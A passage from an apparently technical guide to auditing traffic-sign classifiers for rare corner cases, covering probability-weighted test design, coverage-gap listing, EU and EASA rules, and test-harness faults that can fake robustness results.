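For a traffic-sign classifier, the weights are harder to find than the ratio of cats to dogs. Wiesbrock proposes a probabilistically extended ontology (PEON), which adds probabilities to a structured description of the ODD:

1. The modeller lists the things in the domain and the values that each can take.
2. Each value gets an overall probability, such as the share of driving that takes place in rain.
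3. Rules and functions describe how the values depend on one another, for example that summer is warmer than winter.
4. Algorithms complete this information to a Bayesian network, a graph that gives the probability of each value given the values it depends on.
5. The tester draws representative test cases from the network or uses it to reweight old results.

The main advantage is that the modeller needs far fewer probabilities. The running example has 162 joint probabilities, one for each combination, but only 15 overall probabilities, one for each of the three levels of each feature and one for each of the six scenes. Wiesbrock's own example is obstacle detection for automatic trains.

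The dependencies still have to be estimated or assumed, and the frequency of corner cases is very sensitive to them. In the earlier example, the share of dark, flat, blurred images ranged from one in a million to one in 100, depending on the correlations. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 signs a day and the classifier fails on 20 per cent of such images. It would misread about one such sign every 500 days if the share were one in a million, but 20 a day if it were one in 100. An auditor who isn't sure of the dependencies should report the weighted rate as a range.

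Wiesbrock also argues that results from combinatorial testing are not valid without statistics about the target environment. This is true for claims about overall accuracy, because floods are far more common in a covering array than on real roads. But if a classifier misreads 30 per cent of valid images in one corner, that finding holds however rare the corner is.

### Likelihood or a minimum for every subgroup

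Researchers disagree about whether rare combinations should count for less. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, want tests in every relevant part of the ODD regardless of likelihood. They contrast this with reliability testing, which samples inputs according to how often users produce them. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, also disregard frequency when they derive an ODD from recordings. They merge records of practically the same condition, so a condition seen once affects the shape of the ODD as much as one seen 10,000 times. Both groups work at the German Aerospace Center and share several members, so the two papers largely represent one school of thought.

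The argument for weighting combinations by likelihood is that testing time is limited, and each hour should prevent as much harm as possible. A developer who must reach the same performance on every combination could spend months on one that no vehicle will ever meet. Stefani and colleagues partly accept this argument and would let a tester drop combinations of negligible probability if the certification authority agrees.

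The case for a minimum is that weighting can hide even total failure in a rare corner. In the opening table, raising classifier A's failure rate in the flood corner from 30 to 100 per cent would add only 0.007 percentage points to its weighted failure rate. The weights are also least reliable for rare combinations. The risk also varies between people, since signs beside ice roads may be one in 10,000 of the signs a whole fleet passes but one in 20 of those a driver in Lapland passes.

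A minimum level of performance in every corner inside the ODD is the better pass criterion. Likelihood should decide which failures to repair first and how many images to test beyond the required number. If a corner is too unlikely to be worth testing, the developer can exclude it from the ODD in writing, so that the user knows performance there is not guaranteed. Each corner also needs enough test images, since a corner with 50 images and no failures may still have a true failure rate of more than 5 per cent.

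### Listing the regions nobody has tested

Stefani and colleagues turn coverage of the ODD into a list of gaps. Their method has five steps:

1. Combine parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation.
2. Find out how the remaining parameters depend on one another, and whether the dependence follows from physics or only from data.
3. Remove combinations that cannot occur or do not matter for safety.
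4. Divide each parameter's range into bins, with finer bins where safety is more sensitive.
5. Check which combinations of bins contain at least one executed test, list the rest, and turn them into new tests.

They applied it to VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. One rule removes altitude differences that the aircraft cannot close in the time left. With 10 seconds left, for example, the aircraft can conflict only if they are within about 633 feet of each other vertically. Another rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. Together, the rules cut 192,000 combinations to 76,416. Nearly two million rows of existing simulation data covered only 2,001 of the remaining combinations, or 2.62 per cent. This is unsurprising because the simulations were not designed for coverage.

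Stefani and colleagues describe the reduction as conservative, meaning that it discards no safety-relevant combination, but that depends on strong assumptions. They had already cut the number of combinations from 55.3 million to 192,000 by holding the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed and ignoring the system's previous advice. Aircraft that are moving apart can also change direction. An auditor should check every such exclusion as carefully as the tests themselves.

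The method doesn't yet handle parameters without an order, such as the six scenes, but the auditor can list the gaps by hand. The earlier 52-row plan covers 32 per cent of the combinations, so its list of gaps has 110 entries. Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety, because a combination counts as covered after one test, even if the system gives the wrong answer.

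### Binding rules and guidance

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. Developers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. The article sets no failure rate and doesn't mention corner cases. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the requirements for high-risk systems now take effect on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products.

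Even then, the Act will apply only indirectly to a traffic-sign classifier in a car. For some products, including motor vehicles and civil aviation, the EU relies mainly on sector legislation to incorporate the Act's requirements, so the developer has to check vehicle-approval rules as well as the Act.

For aviation, the most specific request is objective DM-08 in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper. Under this objective, EASA expects the test data to cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Stefani and colleagues, who quote this wording, say that EASA mandates such coverage, but EASA describes Issue 02 as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. An applicant may still have to comply, because EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular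 product.

EASA is developing general rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March, that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal would adapt the framework to individual areas of aviation. Meanwhile, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants whether their validation evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions".

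EASA also commissioned research on how to meet its objectives. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) covers corner cases both when checking whether the data are complete and representative and when checking whether the trained model is robust. It sorts disturbances into the same five levels, from pixel to scenario, that Breitenstein and colleagues use. The consortium tried its methods on air-traffic speech recognition, visual inspection of aircraft for damage, and collision avoidance for drones.

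The consortium, whose findings do not bind EASA, found no single method sufficient. It identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, but no tool it tested could isolate even some of them, so experts still had to interpret the results. It generally advises using the ODD to specify the data in advance and the trained model's behaviour to correct the data afterwards. An auditor can do the same by choosing the corners before the first run and the follow-up tests after it.

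International standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, and a draft of Part 3 defines stability as the ability to give the same output under specified changes to the input. This is the weaker metamorphic relation, which a consistently wrong classifier also satisfies, so the auditor has to report accuracy too. For general test planning, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), part of the ISO/IEC 42119 series, covers risk-based testing, test levels and documentation. A draft in the same series adds formal methods, simulation and statistical analysis.

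| Document | Status in October 2026 | Bearing on corner cases |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding law, but the high-risk duties have not started | Appropriate accuracy and robustness |
| EASA special conditions | Binding on the applicant concerned | Objectives that EASA selects for that product |
| EASA's 2025 proposal | Draft rules | General specifications for AI assurance |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Test data that cover the whole ODD |
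| MLEAP report | Research | Methods for completeness and robustness |
| ISO/IEC 24029 and 42119 | Voluntary standards, some still drafts | Robustness assessment and test documentation |

### Choices that can manufacture a result

A report can follow all of this guidance and still be wrong because of a fault in the test program. Li and colleagues reported such faults in their own audit of five safety benchmarks for language models. On two benchmarks, their program changed the labels of the answer options, but the scoring code left the labels out of its prompts. Every altered prompt was therefore identical to the original, so the model seemed perfectly stable. A check on another part of the program had put the share of such empty changes at only 0.2 and 1.8 per cent.

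Another fault made one model look worse than it was on one benchmark, because the program recognised an answer in only 44 per cent of the model's responses and counted the rest as wrong. A third fault arose during a repair, when the new scoring code looked for the answer only among the most probable words. If the answer wasn't there, the measured effect of every change became exactly zero.

Their evidence comes from text benchmarks and only two models, but empty changes are just as easy to make with images. Many programs standardise each image before the network sees it, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If the tester has changed every pixel from Y to aY + b, with a positive, the result is

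(aY + b − (aμ + b)) / (aC) = (Y − μ) / C

which is the same as for the original image, apart from clipping and rounding. All the tests of brightness and contrast would then be repeats of the nominal case. If the vehicle's software also standardises images, the classifier really is insensitive to these changes. If only the test program does so, the pass is false.

The tester can catch this by saving the exact numbers that enter the network and measuring brightness, contrast and sharpness from them. Including a few images with known results also helps, such as a completely black one that should never score as a legible sign. The tester has to repeat these checks after any repair to the program.

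Li and colleagues propose six checks that a result must pass before anyone treats it as confirmed. None of their ten model-benchmark pairs could have passed, because two of the checks were still only proposals. The useful part of their approach is the rule to withhold a conclusion until the checks are complete.

### Contents of an audit report

The report should let another auditor repeat the test and see where its conclusions stop.

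| Item | What the auditor should state |
|---|---|
| Domain | The ODD, the camera, the classifier's version and all processing before the network |
| Levels | The measured range for each feature level, the area measured, and the settings and order of the operations |
| Exclusions | Every combination left out, with the reason: impossible, outside the ODD or too expensive |
| Selection rule | How the tester chose the combinations, which choices came before the first run, and how many combinations the tester compared |
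| Seeds | The base pictures, the number of versions of each, and the random-number seeds that reproduce them |
| Validity review | Who checked the images, what they saw, how many they rejected, and the share of illegible images |
| Failures with controls | Failures and valid images for each combination, confidence intervals, fresh retests, and results for the same signs with one factor changed |
| Untested regions | The combinations without any test and the gaps between the tested levels |

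A finding might read: "The classifier misread 44 of 400 valid images of dark, low-contrast, blurred signs in flood water (11 per cent, 95 per cent interval 8 to 14). These were fresh images made from 400 base pictures. In the controls, it misread 2 per cent of images with flood water alone, 1 per cent with darkness alone, 1 per cent with low contrast alone and 3 per cent with blur alone." If each failure had only one of these causes, the combined rate would be at most 7 per cent. The result therefore suggests an interaction, although uncertainty in the control rates leaves some doubt.
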